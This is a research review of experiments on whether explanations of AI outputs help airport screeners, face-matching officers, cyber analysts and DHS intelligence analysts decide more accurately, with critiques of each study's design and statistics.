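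CHIMERAS, a later project at Arizona State University, is meant to fix some of these problems. CAOE's *CHIMERAS*, a page from the DHS-funded centre that supports the project, acknowledges that some algorithms in earlier studies performed worse than the officers, which limited what the two could achieve together. The researchers are therefore reworking the algorithms to perform at least as well as people. They plan to compare different explanations and different orders of decision-making, using Facewise and a simulated baggage scanner, first with online participants and experts and later at airports. Varying explanations and decision order separately could show the effect of each, which the first Facewise experiment couldn't do. The page gives no results.

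A field trial would also need a measure of success that TSA lacks. PCLOB found that TSA has no figures on how many impostors its checks detect and no estimate of how many they miss. PCLOB recommended using impostors to test both officers and machines. Until TSA runs these tests, it can measure whether a new display speeds up the queue but not whether it improves security.

### When the system searches for a face

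A one-to-many search compares one face with a gallery of stored pictures to look for that person among them, without starting from a document. In spring 2025, TSA was testing such a system at ten airports with travellers who had opted in. Each airport's daily gallery typically held a few thousand people, all due to fly from there.

False matches become more likely as the gallery grows. Suppose that the threshold lets through one wrong pair in 100,000 and that errors are independent. The chance of at least one false match in a gallery of N people who don't include the traveller is

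1 − (1 − 0.00001)^N

This is about 3% for 3,000 people and over 99.99% for a million. Operators can raise the threshold to compensate, but the system will then miss more people who are in the gallery.

People are not good at correcting these errors. Carragher and Hancock describe a 2015 experiment by White, Dunn and others in which commercial software searched millions of pictures and returned the eight most similar faces. Participants picked out the right person in only 45% of the lists that included that person, and correctly rejected only 45% of the lists that didn't. Passport staff who used the software every day also made mistakes on more than half the lists. The task is hard because the software has already discarded everyone who looks clearly different.

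Immigration officers now use face recognition in the field, under harder conditions than at a checkpoint. PCLOB's view that good systems can outperform trained people applies to airports, where cameras and lighting are good and travellers look straight ahead. On the street, agents may have to photograph someone in poor light, and the person may have no document to check the result against.

Agents' instructions for handling a match therefore matter a great deal. In 2023, DHS issued a directive against basing civil enforcement on face recognition alone. PCLOB has urged DHS to put the directive back on its website and confirm that it still applies, or to issue a similar policy. By contrast, Mobile Fortify reportedly displays an instruction on whether to have the person detained. In Howard's experiment, a printed label with no authority behind it shifted people's judgement of a face. An instruction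 from an official system may well shift an agent's judgement further, though none of these experiments tested agents in the field. A confidence score beside that instruction would be a poor safeguard, because people made little use of scores in the laboratory. Agents would be more likely to catch a false match if they had to find evidence of the person's identity that didn't come from the app.

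## Do explanations help officers screen baggage?

In two experiments on simulated baggage screening, people were no more accurate with explanations than without them, though some explanations changed how often people accepted the AI's errors. One experiment tested explanations of individual AI outputs, and the other tested a general account of why the system makes mistakes. Neither used trained officers. Research on officers has mostly studied the red frame without explanations. The frame can help officers find a bomb but may also cause them to miss a knife elsewhere in the bag.

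### What the officer has to do

Officers search X-ray images for guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items. *Some cues are more equal than others* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2020) explains that an item can be hard to find because it lies at an unfamiliar angle, another object covers it, or the bag is so full that nothing stands out. Many airports allow 15 seconds per image.

Real weapons are extremely rare, so airports project stored images of prohibited items onto images of passengers' bags and send staff through with simulated weapons. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that this raises the share of bags with a prohibited item to about 2% to 4%. It also reports that modern explosives detection software flags 75% to 90% of bombs and 6% to 20% of harmless bags.

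Most alarms are therefore false. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 bags contain a simulated bomb, and that the software flags 75% of those bags and 7% of the rest. It will flag about 23 bags with simulated bombs and 68 harmless ones, so only one alarm in four will be correct. Without the simulated bombs, nearly every alarm would be false.

### Is a red frame an explanation?

Psychologists who study screening call the frame a direct cue, because it shows officers where to look. An indirect cue warns them about the bag as a whole. *AI in Airport Security* (Holden, Lane and colleagues, 2026), a guidebook sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration, instead treats frames as explainable AI. It groups them with saliency maps as overlays that show officers the model's reasoning.

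The frame is both a cue and a limited explanation. It can show an officer that the software flagged a bag because of a hair dryer, but not why the software mistook the hair dryer for a bomb. A saliency map can add a little more detail by showing that the dryer's motor affected the output more than its cable did. But in a crowded suitcase, the map and the frame may mark much the same spot, so researchers would have to compare the two to find out whether the extra detail matters.

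The guidebook describes how airports use frames when screening their own workers. Software isolates suspicious shapes in the image, classifies them and uses a confidence score to select which ones an officer should review. The officer must then confirm the threat on the screen before anyone searches the bag, so even a correct alarm won't lead to a search if the officer doesn't believe it.

Some newer systems also let officers ask a language model questions in plain English, such as why the software flagged a particular bag. The language model is separate from the detector, so its answer may read well but misdescribe what the detector did.

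Holden and colleagues write that visual explanations support officers' decisions and improve trust, but the study they cite for this is about an algorithm that predicts passenger numbers at an airport, not baggage screening.

### What frames do for trained officers

*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) compared 30 certified screeners with 30 students. Half of each group worked without help. The others could switch between no help, a warning about the whole bag and a red frame around the suspicious object. Half the images contained a gun or a knife. The software raised an alarm for every image with a weapon, but it sometimes flagged a harmless bag or framed the wrong object.

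| | Students alone | Students with software | Screeners alone | Screeners with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.15 | 1.49 | 2.29 | 2.33 |
| Weapons correctly located | 42% | 57% | 74% | 78% |

The students clearly improved, but the screeners' gains were too small to distinguish from chance. With only 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Guns and knives are also fairly easy for trained staff to spot, which leaves less room for software to help.

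Frames are more useful when the threat is harder to see. In the 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, 98 professional screeners looked for weapons and bombs built into laptops and other electrical devices. When the devices were in separate trays, they found more bombs with frames than without. Detection fell when the devices stayed inside bags.

Even with the frames, officers found fewer bombs than the software. It flagged 75% of the bombs, but officers dismissed 42% of these correct alarms when the devices were in trays and 54% when they were in bags. Of the bombs the software had not flagged, officers missed 60% in trays and 82% in bags. These figures imply that officers found about 54% of the bombs in trays and 39% of those in bags. They would have caught 75% by sending every flagged item for a search.

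Huegli and colleagues attribute the missed unflagged bombs to officers relying too much on the software. Another reason may be that many of the unflagged bombs were too hard to see. Officers who worked without the software found fewer of the bombs in trays than those who had it, so they must have missed nearly half of them or more.

*Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment with a similar simulated system. Officers detected 90% to 93% of bombs that were not built into electrical devices when the software flagged only 75% of them. Trained officers recognise a bomb by its power source, trigger, detonator, explosive charge and connecting wires, all of which a laptop can hide.

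The two results fit Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps when people can use it to verify the answer. An officer who can see the parts of a bomb inside the frame can confirm the alarm. If the officer sees only an ordinary laptop, the frame gives no reason to believe the alarm, especially when most alarms are false. Reporting what the scanner measured might help in that case, for instance that part of the laptop is as dense as an explosive, but none of these experiments tested such an explanation.

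### Saliency maps and similar cases

In *Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of individual AI outputs. Like the Facewise experiment on identity checks, this was an Arizona State University study with DHS funding. The researchers recruited members of the US public online and analysed results from 280 of them.

Each participant screened 39 bags for objects such as guns, knives and scissors. The AI was right about the first 12 bags, wrong about the next three and right about the last 24. Participants first said whether they agreed with the AI. They could then open the bag, which always showed the correct answer but took ten seconds. They earned 15 cents for each correct decision and had 30 minutes in total.

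When the AI reported a prohibited item, some participants saw a saliency map. Others saw two similar items of the same type from the AI's training images. A control group received no explanation.

Wang and colleagues also varied whether people who received explanations got them for every bag, only for difficult bags, or on request. The three errors were either all false alarms or all missed threats. The study had 14 conditions in total. Twelve combined the two kinds of explanation, three ways of delivering them and two kinds of error, and the other two were control conditions, one for each kind of error.

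| Comparison | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy of final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps against no explanation, over all bags | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Similar cases against no explanation, over all bags | Higher with similar cases | No significant difference |
| Saliency maps against similar cases, during the three errors | Lower with saliency maps | Higher with saliency maps |

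The comparisons against no explanation include only the 121 people who saw an explanation for every bag or for none. The last row covers 232 people who viewed explanations both before and after the errors.

While the AI was making errors, the odds of agreeing with it were 0.30 times as high with saliency maps as with similar cases. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For example, if half the people with similar cases had agreed with a wrong answer, a ratio of 0.30 would mean about 23% of those with saliency maps did. The odds of a correct final decision were about four times as high with the maps. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanations before or after the errors.

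This doesn't show that saliency maps are better than no explanation when the AI is wrong. The maps may have made people more careful, or the similar cases may have made them less careful. The second seems more likely, because similar cases raised agreement over the whole test and maps did not.

Wang and colleagues suggest that showing people similar cases gave them false confidence. If the AI mistakes a pen for a knife and shows two real knives beside it, the pen may start to look like a knife. They note that other studies had better results with similar cases from several categories, which let people compare the alternatives. In baggage screening, the display could show two knives and two pens.

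The similar cases may not have been faithful explanations either, because separate image-search software selected them. The researchers also created the three errors by altering the AI's results, so the accompanying explanations couldn't reveal the cause of a real mistake.

The lack of an overall gain in accuracy is fairly weak evidence against explanations. In a pilot test, people detected threats with 91.3% accuracy without AI, so there was little room for improvement. The AI was also right about 36 of the 39 bags, and people could easily judge the other three for themselves.

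Participants who got explanations on request considered the AI more dependable than those who saw one for every bag, and reported more trust and confidence in it, but they were no more accurate.

### Why a missed threat is hard to explain

When the software misses a knife, it has no object to highlight. Wang and colleagues point out that a saliency map for a bag the AI considers safe might highlight an empty area, and similar cases might just show two other harmless bags. They instead gave participants a sentence saying that the AI had found nothing with the attributes of a prohibited item, or nothing that looked like one. This added almost nothing to what people could already tell from the lack of an alarm.

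A better display would solve only part of the problem. The software has to rule out every object in a bag to conclude that the bag is safe, so a full explanation would have to cover them all. If the model barely responded to the knife, a map of its responses won't reveal the mistake. If the response was strong but fell just below the alarm threshold, the display could mark the knife. But it would also have to mark objects in harmless bags that came close to the threshold, which would give officers many more objects to check.

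In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, participants opened bags more often during false alarms than during misses. Those who could request explanations also requested them much more often during false alarms. They may have learned that the explanation they got when there was no alarm was useless.

People who had experienced misses also rated the AI as less harmful and as having more integrity than people who had experienced false alarms did. In security, a missed weapon is usually a worse error than a false alarm. Wang and colleagues suggest that pictures explaining the false alarms made the AI's faults more obvious. If so, explaining only alarms could make officers too suspicious of alarms and not suspicious enough when the AI raises no alarm.

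This also complicates the comparison between saliency maps and similar cases. About half the participants experienced only misses, so they saw no picture during the three errors. The odds ratio of 0.30 combines their results with those of participants who did.

### Explaining why the system fails

An agency could also explain the software's weaknesses once, before officers start work. In a 2020 experiment, Chavaillaz and colleagues asked 120 psychology students to look for guns and knives in 256 X-ray images. All the students knew that the software could be wrong. Half also read a short explanation that it might mistake a harmless object for a weapon because the two looked alike.

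The explanation did not improve detection, but it slowed the students down. Their average response time on images with a weapon rose from 1.37 to 1.59 seconds. On harmless images, it rose from 3.54 to 4.50 seconds among students whose software was right 72% of the time, but did not change significantly among those whose software was right 91% of the time. The explanation had no significant effect on trust.

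Chavaillaz and colleagues also varied how plausible the software's false alarms were. Some students saw frames around objects shaped like weapons, such as part of a suitcase's wheel assembly that resembled a gun. Others saw frames around objects that looked nothing like weapons, such as a plastic box. Sensitivity (d') was 2.14 with plausible false alarms and 2.57 with implausible ones. At those sensitivities, someone who searches 10% of harmless bags would find about 81% of the weapons with plausible false alarms and about 90% with implausible ones. The paper's abstract gives the opposite result, but its results section and discussion both state that plausible false alarms did more harm.

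The explanation warned students about objects that look like weapons but included no instructions for telling the two apart. Half the students who read it then saw false alarms on objects that did not resemble weapons, so the explanation didn't match those errors. Chavaillaz and colleagues recommend testing longer training with examples and feedback on people's answers. This is consistent with Berger and colleagues' finding that people tended to do better with explanations in studies that also gave feedback.

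The harm from plausible errors could matter more as detectors improve. A better detector may stop mistaking plastic boxes for guns but still make the errors that also fool people. Chavaillaz and colleagues warn that officers could then perform worse, at least on the alarms that are still wrong.

### When the frame is in the wrong place

The software may draw a frame around a harmless object in a bag that contains a weapon elsewhere, which researchers call a miscue. In the 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, the software searched only for explosives, while officers also had to find guns and knives. The researchers tested 112 professional screeners and analysed the results of 99.

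One group of officers saw 32 incorrect alarms, all on harmless bags. A second group's 32 were all miscues, meaning alarms on bags with a gun or knife outside the frame, and a third group had 16 of each kind. The detection rate for knives was about eight percentage points lower in the two groups with miscues than in the group without them. The effect on guns, which are easier to spot, was smaller and less consistent, and bomb detection did not differ significantly.

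Officers recognised many of the incorrect alarms but still missed knives. Huegli and colleagues suggest that officers may have stopped searching once they had checked the area the software had framed. An explanation such as a saliency map could make this worse by quickly convincing an officer that the software reacted to a harmless bottle. The officer may then clear the whole bag without looking for a knife. In a test that measured only how well officers judged the alarm, the explanation would appear to have helped.

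Miscues may not be the whole explanation. They affected half the knife images in one group and only a quarter in the other, yet both groups found similarly few knives. Huegli and colleagues suggest that officers found it harder to adapt when some incorrect alarms were on harmless bags and others on bags with weapons.

The loss would probably be smaller at a real checkpoint. If explosives software raises false alarms on 7% of bags, whether or not they contain a knife, only about 7% of bags with a knife will have a frame in the wrong place. But a smuggler could pack something to set off the alarm. Huegli and colleagues would send every flagged bag for a further search and still have officers inspect the image for other weapons. The guidebook's procedure is riskier in this respect because an officer who dismisses the alarm on screen can clear the bag without a search.

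### From test bags to real ones

The experiments differed both in who took part and in how often a prohibited item appeared.

| Experiment | People analysed | Share of images with a prohibited item |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | 280 members of the public | About two-thirds |
| Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2019 | 30 screeners and 30 students | 50% |
| Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2020 | 120 students | 50% |
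| Huegli and colleagues, 2025 | 99 screeners | 24% |
| Huegli and colleagues, 2022 | 98 screeners | 12.5% |

Wang and colleagues defend their choice of participants by arguing that US screening officers need only a high school education and that many leave the job early. But even new officers have more training than a tutorial video provides. Chavaillaz and colleagues cite a study of 5,717 screeners in which detection improved rapidly over about the first 50 hours of computer-based training. The certified screeners in their 2019 experiment had at most three years' experience, yet their sensitivity without software was about twice the students'.

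Trained officers might respond to explanations differently from the public. They already know what a knife looks like from many angles, so two more pictures of knives may neither help nor mislead them much. A saliency map might be less useful to someone who would have noticed the object anyway. The 2019 results are a reason to expect officers to benefit less than the public, at least with familiar weapons, but that experiment tested frames and warnings, not saliency maps or pictures of similar cases.

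How often threats appear affects what people learn about the software. Participants in the false-alarm conditions of Wang and colleagues' experiment saw 24 correct alarms and three incorrect ones, so accepting an alarm was usually right. Officers at a checkpoint will mostly see explanations of false alarms, and almost never one of a correct alarm about a real bomb.

In June 2025, CASRA, a Swiss research centre for aviation security, described an eye-tracking experiment on how professional officers use software that highlights guns and knives, but it had not yet analysed the data. The experiment was designed to measure how much a correct highlight improves detection, whether officers do worse when the software misses a threat, and whether they search less attentively when they have the software. Eye-tracking could show whether officers who miss a knife never looked at it or looked at it without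 recognising it. An explanation that draws attention to the right place might help officers who never looked, but those who looked without recognising the knife probably need better training.

Wang and colleagues have also begun a field study with TSA officers.

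## Do explanations help cyber defenders and intelligence analysts?

Cyber defenders and intelligence analysts have more time than screening officers to read an explanation, and more ways to follow it up. But when researchers from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories gave explanations to a working cyber defence team, the analysts hardly ever opened them. In an experiment with 23 DHS intelligence analysts, a fuller display seemed more credible but did not lead to significantly better reports. Both studies were too small to rule out a useful effect on accuracy. Larger experiments with language models suggest that links to sources help people reject wrong answers more than written reasons do, although the participants were answering general-knowledge questions.

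### Explanations that analysts seldom opened

*Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, a 2022 conference paper by Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, describes adding an explanation display to live malware triage. A team of 11 analysts decided which automated alerts about suspicious files, such as PDFs, deserved further investigation. A classifier labelled each file malicious, benign or uncertain. The new display used TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for decision trees, to list the ten features that most influenced the label. Red bars marked features typical of malware, and green bars those typical of harmless files.

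The team already had an older explanation tool, so the study compared two displays and did not test whether having an explanation was better than having none. To avoid interrupting the analysts, the researchers recorded clicks and decisions automatically for 36 days before the change and 43 days after it. The classifier triggered 2,834 alerts in that time, and analysts promoted 17 of them to "events", which receive deeper analysis.

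| | Before the new display | After |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 9 | 8 |
| Events in which an analyst opened an explanation | 2 | 2 |
| Events in which analysts agreed with a definite label | 9 of 9 | 6 of 7 |
| How long the events with opened explanations lasted | 48 and 121 minutes | 52 minutes and 23 hours |

The researchers also sent the analysts a questionnaire about trust and satisfaction, and one of the 11 completed it.

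In a talk of the same title, Morris (2022) said the team considered the deployment a failure because incident handlers didn't use the tool. One reason was that analysts did most of their work in an incident tracking system, which showed the classifier's label but not the explanation. To see the explanation, they had to switch to a separate file-scanning program and expand a menu. The researchers held a one-day training session, but some analysts couldn't attend and later gave that as their reason for not using the tool.

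Moving the display might not have been enough. Other software removes easily recognised malware first, so analysts see the hard cases, on which several detectors often disagree. Learning why one detector produced its label doesn't settle the disagreement. The analysts could instead examine the file itself, or use data views that earlier analysts had helped to design. Nyre-Yu and colleagues concluded that they had been wrong to assume that understanding why the model produced its output would help with triage.

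This weakens the earlier argument that malware alerts are the best case for explaining an output at the moment of decision, because the Sandia display gave analysts few clear leads. It used feature names such as "pdf text keyword view", which could mean several things to anyone who hadn't built the model. Analysts had to open another tool to see what in the file had triggered a feature.

The paper's abstract states that the explanations did not improve analysts' accuracy, but the study could not measure accuracy. Analysts opened only four explanations, two of them in the old tool. The researchers recorded whether analysts agreed with the classifier, not whether they were right. They also examined only the 17 promoted events, so an explanation that led an analyst to dismiss an alert, rightly or wrongly, would not appear in the results.

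If analysts judged 80% of events correctly without an explanation and 90% with one (invented figures), researchers would need about 200 events with explanations and 200 without to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The team opened the new explanations in two events in 43 days. At that rate, collecting 200 would have taken nearly 12 years.

### What the model's maintainers wanted

Nyre-Yu and colleagues then interviewed three people who built or maintained the model or supported those who did. Maintainers look for wrong predictions, decide whether the files are malicious, and add useful cases to the training data. Unlike the analysts, they regularly need to know why the model made a mistake.

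All three said the display lacked a confidence score and the output would be hard to judge without one. The display also listed only ten of the hundreds of features the model used. If those ten pushed the score up by 0.30 and the others pushed it down by 0.28, the display would look like strong evidence of malware even though the file was close to the borderline. The interviewees suggested showing the totals for and against, along with the part of the file that triggered each feature. They also wanted to find and compare similar files.

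The interviews showed that the main maintainer trusted the analysts' decisions more than the model's, while the analysts tended to agree with the model. If a maintainer treats that agreement as independent confirmation, a mistake that an analyst and the model both make could enter the training data as a correct answer. Maintainers sometimes reanalyze files themselves, which should catch some of these errors.

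The interviews establish only that maintainers were interested in explanations. Nobody tested whether the display helped them to build a better model.

### Experiments with simulated alerts

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four kinds of explanation in a controlled experiment. One kind was counterfactual, for example that an alert would have had lower priority if its source address had not been on a list of known threats. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students judged whether simulated alerts were real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives. Each person saw four alerts with each kind of explanation.

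| Explanation | Accuracy | Average time | Workload rating (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar, with a rationale on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 |

Participants were least accurate when they saw only the confidence bar. The Sandia maintainers wanted a confidence score in addition to other information, so this result doesn't contradict their preference. Participants read written rationales quickly, and novices sometimes accepted them without much thought.

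These figures can't show whether any of the explanations helped, because nobody worked without one. Rajhans also doesn't report how often the AI was right, or how often people followed it when it was wrong. The differences between displays are also less certain than they look. Each person saw only four alerts per explanation, so the 17-point gap between the best and worst displays amounts to less than one alert per person. By a rough calculation, the 11-point gap between the combined display and the written rationale could well be chance, because each figure rests on only 96 decisions, though Rajhans reports it as highly significant (p = .002). Rajhans, a manager at the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, advises caution because of the small sample.

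Two other studies compared people working with and without an AI assistant. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues tested a tool that suggests which information to consult about a network alert, such as packet counts or traffic content. It learned what to suggest from investigations by simulated analysts, because records of real ones are scarce. The tool also used SHAP to show evidence for and against each type of attack, without recommending an answer. With the tool, thirteen people who were not security analysts were 21.1% more accurate and took 24% less time. They got the suggestions and the SHAP evidence together, so either could account for the improvement.

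Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, let non-experts question a chatbot about phishing emails or records of network traffic. With its help, the 34 participants who judged emails raised fewer false alarms, and the 24 who judged network traffic missed fewer intrusions. But people accepted answers more readily when the chatbot sounded certain, whether or not it was right. Everyone in the network group judged two samples alone before judging two more with the chatbot, so practice might explain part of the group's improvement. The chatbots used Llama 2 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

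### Tools designed with the analysts

If location was the main problem at Sandia, a tool built into analysts' normal work should do better. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a literature survey, cites earlier work reporting that explanations are more useful as part of the tools analysts already use than in a separate panel. Common obstacles are poor connections between tools, explanations that don't correspond to security concepts, and delays during live investigations. The survey suggests that language models could translate feature scores into terms analysts use. In one project, researchers gave a language model details of the network protocol and other context, and analysts rated its explanations as more accurate and actionable than those it wrote without that information. These ratings don't measure whether the analysts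 then made better decisions.

Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026), in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, took the opposite approach to the Sandia team. Two doctoral students spent six months in a multinational company's security operations centre before and during the design of tools for its analysts. They attended training and meetings, did some of the analysts' tasks and noted where the work was slow or repetitive. They then built language-model tools to investigate the causes of incidents, identify machines on the network and write database queries. Analysts saw regular demonstrations, suggested changes and eventually supplied their own examples for the tools to use.

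The 18 participants, who included managers and members of neighbouring security teams, were sceptical at first but came to use the tools regularly. This suggests that analysts will adopt AI that fits their work. It is weaker evidence about explanations, because tools that write queries or gather scattered records save analysts work, whereas the Sandia display gave them more to read. Regular use also doesn't show that analysts made fewer mistakes. Hahn and colleagues cite the Sandia study as having found no improvement in accuracy, although the study was too small to establish that.

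Analysts who do adopt a tool may trust it too much. Over-reliance on language models was a central concern in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study with 25 security operations staff. Hahn and colleagues describe an experiment by Kramer and others, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, that gives some support to this concern. Summaries that a language model wrote on its own often omitted critical details or contained errors. When analysts worked on the summaries with the model, the results could be more readable and consistent, and took less effort.

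### An experiment with DHS intelligence analysts

The Arizona State University group that tested Facewise on screening officers ran a similar experiment with intelligence analysts. Salehi and colleagues built READIT, a simulated system that sorts and summarises documents, and again used the MAST checklist to design a fuller and a sparser version. They recruited 25 DHS analysts, 23 of whom completed the study. Eleven used the fuller version and 12 used the sparser one.

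The analysts had about an hour to search news articles from a fictional city for signs of a terrorist plot that had gone unnoticed for five months. They then wrote a 250-word report on the kind of activity and the group behind it. The researchers had included misleading documents that together pointed to other plausible culprits.

Both versions grouped the articles by topic, summarised them and showed how closely the topics were related. The fuller version added:

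- the original articles, where the sparser version showed only summaries
- an account of the models, their training data and possible biases
- scores for how well each keyword fitted its topic and how similar two topics were
- a bubble chart of topics, and filters by topic and location
- information about similar searches by other agencies.

Two researchers scored each report from 1 to 5. A report got 5 if it relied only on documents about the real plot, and a low score if it relied mainly on the misleading ones. The researchers agreed on about 74% of the reports and used the lower score for the rest.

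| | Fuller display | Sparser display | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST rating (9 to 36) | 27.8 | 19.9 | .002 |
| Credibility | 5.39 | 4.44 | .033 |
| Trust, first scale | 5.11 | 4.42 | .119 |
| Trust, second scale | 4.57 | 3.73 | .135 |
| Report score (1 to 5) | 2.82 | 3.33 | .505 |
| Average response time | 274 seconds | 214 seconds | .137 |

Analysts considered the fuller display more credible, but those who used it wrote slightly worse reports on average. The difference in scores could easily be due to chance. The published averages and standard deviations are compatible with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about one. If two analysts with the fuller display had scored 5 instead of 1, their group would have had the higher average. Scores varied widely within each group, which suggests that many analysts either found the plot or followed a false trail.

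*PADTHAI-MM* (2024), which describes how the group designed READIT, reports an evaluation in which participants also trusted the fuller version significantly more. In the later paper, neither overall trust score differed significantly between versions, though analysts with the fuller display gave higher ratings on questions about the system's purpose. With so few participants, the result may depend on how researchers combine the questions.

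The bubble chart may have done some harm. In pilot tests, non-experts took the largest bubbles for the most important topics, but size showed only how often a topic came up. Someone looking for a hidden plot may need the topics in the small bubbles. The researchers explained the chart in a training video but did not check whether the analysts had understood it.

Access to the original articles should have helped, because analysts could use them to check the summaries. Salehi and colleagues don't report how often analysts opened the articles. As at Sandia, analysts may not have used a helpful feature, or they may have spent so long reading that they had less time to think about the plot.

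### Language models for summaries and casework

In March 2024, DHS announced three pilots of generative AI. Homeland Security Investigations, part of ICE, would use a language model to search and summarise investigative reports. US Citizenship and Immigration Services would use one to help train officers who interview refugees, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency would use one to help local governments draft plans for reducing disaster risks.

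The investigators' tool raises the hardest questions about explanation because a wrong or incomplete summary could lead someone to pursue the wrong person or drop a good lead. Staff opinions and time savings would not show how often this happens, so DHS would need to plant errors and omissions in some summaries and compare how many investigators notice them with different displays, such as a summary alone, one with written reasons and one with links to the original reports.

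MEGAWATT, another Arizona State University project, was intended to apply the MAST checklist to language models. According to CAOE's *Enhancing AI for Homeland Security*, the project assessed how well ChatGPT summarised text, picked out key details and built timelines from large amounts of material. It was also meant to test whether adding a few worked examples to a prompt improved the answers, and whether being able to converse with the system made people trust it more than other AI tools. CAOE now lists MEGAWATT as a past project, but its description gives no results.

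MAST may be a poor test of language models on two of its criteria, which assess whether a system explains its uncertainty and its logic. A language model can write a fluent paragraph about both, which could earn a high score even if it omits what actually determined the answer. The READIT result is another reason for caution, because the display with much higher MAST ratings did not lead to better reports.

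The University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* describes a related study by John Borek and Seth Marcotte, supported by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. They rated the output of Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot on the intelligence community's scale for analytic standards and compared it with human analysts' work. These ratings assess the written product, so it would take a different experiment to test whether readers notice mistakes in it.

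### Written reasons, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes such an experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a fictional language model called Theta. Theta answered half the questions correctly, but participants didn't know how accurate it was. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

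| What came with the answer | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | People agreed more often | People agreed more often |
| Links to sources | People agreed more often, but the effect was smaller | People agreed less often |

The explanations gave reasons why the answer was true and were not presented as accounts of how the model had reached it. For the Brazil question, the explanation gave the country's population as about 213 million of the continent's 440 million, or 48%. A reader can check the division from the explanation alone, but not the two population figures. A link to a source lets the reader check those too, which may be why sources made people more selective about which answers they accepted, while explanations only made them more likely to agree.

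People also accepted a wrong answer less often when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or there was none. Only three of the 12 explanations of wrong answers contained contradictions, and these came from the original AI responses, so those questions may also have differed in other ways. Contradictions are an unreliable safeguard because a wrong summary can be consistent.

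Before the experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer similar questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people accepted it in nine of them. The participants then tried the same questions again and asked ChatGPT for more detail, such as step-by-step reasons or an argument against its first answer. They kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. An analyst who asks a language model to justify a doubtful summary may therefore become more confident without being better informed.

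Checking sources worked better. One participant wanted to know how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT got the board size wrong, and the participant discovered this only by looking at the sources. People still gave ChatGPT's wrong answer in four of the 30 cases in which they checked sources.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), suggests a reason for these results. Sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave a similar account of their maze experiments, in which explanations worked only when they saved people enough effort. The review also found little benefit from general warnings. Medical students who saw the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes followed its diagnostic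 advice about as much as students who didn't see it. Telling people where a system tends to fail was more promising, and helped them detect errors in three different tasks. For an intelligence tool, that might mean warning analysts that the tool often confuses people with similar names.

Blanchard and colleagues also note that nearly all the studies measured whether people followed the AI, but few measured whether they doubted the answer or tried to check it. If an analyst accepts a false summary, the agency needs to know whether the analyst suspected nothing, had no time to check, or checked and missed the error, because each problem needs a different remedy.

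Written analysis does not always affect people's decisions. *From Text to Trust* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants predicted people's incomes and whether offenders would reoffend. Some participants saw a language model's analysis of the case alongside another AI model's prediction. The analysis did not significantly change their accuracy or how often they accepted wrong predictions, whether it appeared all at once or in stages.

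Whether explanations help may depend on the type of question. A source can show how many people live in Brazil, but no passage in a file can prove that someone will reoffend. Intelligence work involves both kinds of question. A link can confirm that a report mentions a threat against a port, but analysts would still have to weigh the evidence themselves to forecast whether an attack will follow.

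Even for factual statements, an analyst can use a link to check only that the summary matches the report, which may be mistaken or based on an informant's lie. As in the earlier immigration example, links also don't reveal omissions, which were one of the main faults of the automatic summaries in Kramer's experiment. Some links don't support the statement they accompany, as Kim and colleagues note of AI search engines. An analyst who sees a link but never opens it could trust the summary for no good reason.

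### Evidence that someone can review and replay

Mark Bailey argues in *Why Explainable AI Is Not Enough for Homeland Security Operations*, a July 2026 HSToday column, that an explanation is a weak basis for a warning unless people can trace it to evidence. A system might report a risk score of 0.87 and add that recent activity raised it. Bailey wants operators and reviewers to be able to see which sources contributed, what changed and over what period. He also wants them to be able to rerun the same data and get the same result, or find out why it differs.

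Bailey also argues that many warnings depend on relationships between events. At a large public gathering, a drone sighting, a failed login and a transport delay may each mean little, but a new connection between them could matter. Bailey calls detecting such changes "structural warning" and recommends methods from topology, the mathematics of shape and connection.

A simple version counts the separate groups in a network. Suppose that a port's payroll computers are all connected to one another, as are its crane controllers, but nothing connects the two groups. If a single login links them, two groups become one, even if the login looks ordinary by itself. The number of independent loops can also be revealing, because a new loop means that there is now a second route between two machines:

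loops = connections − machines + groups

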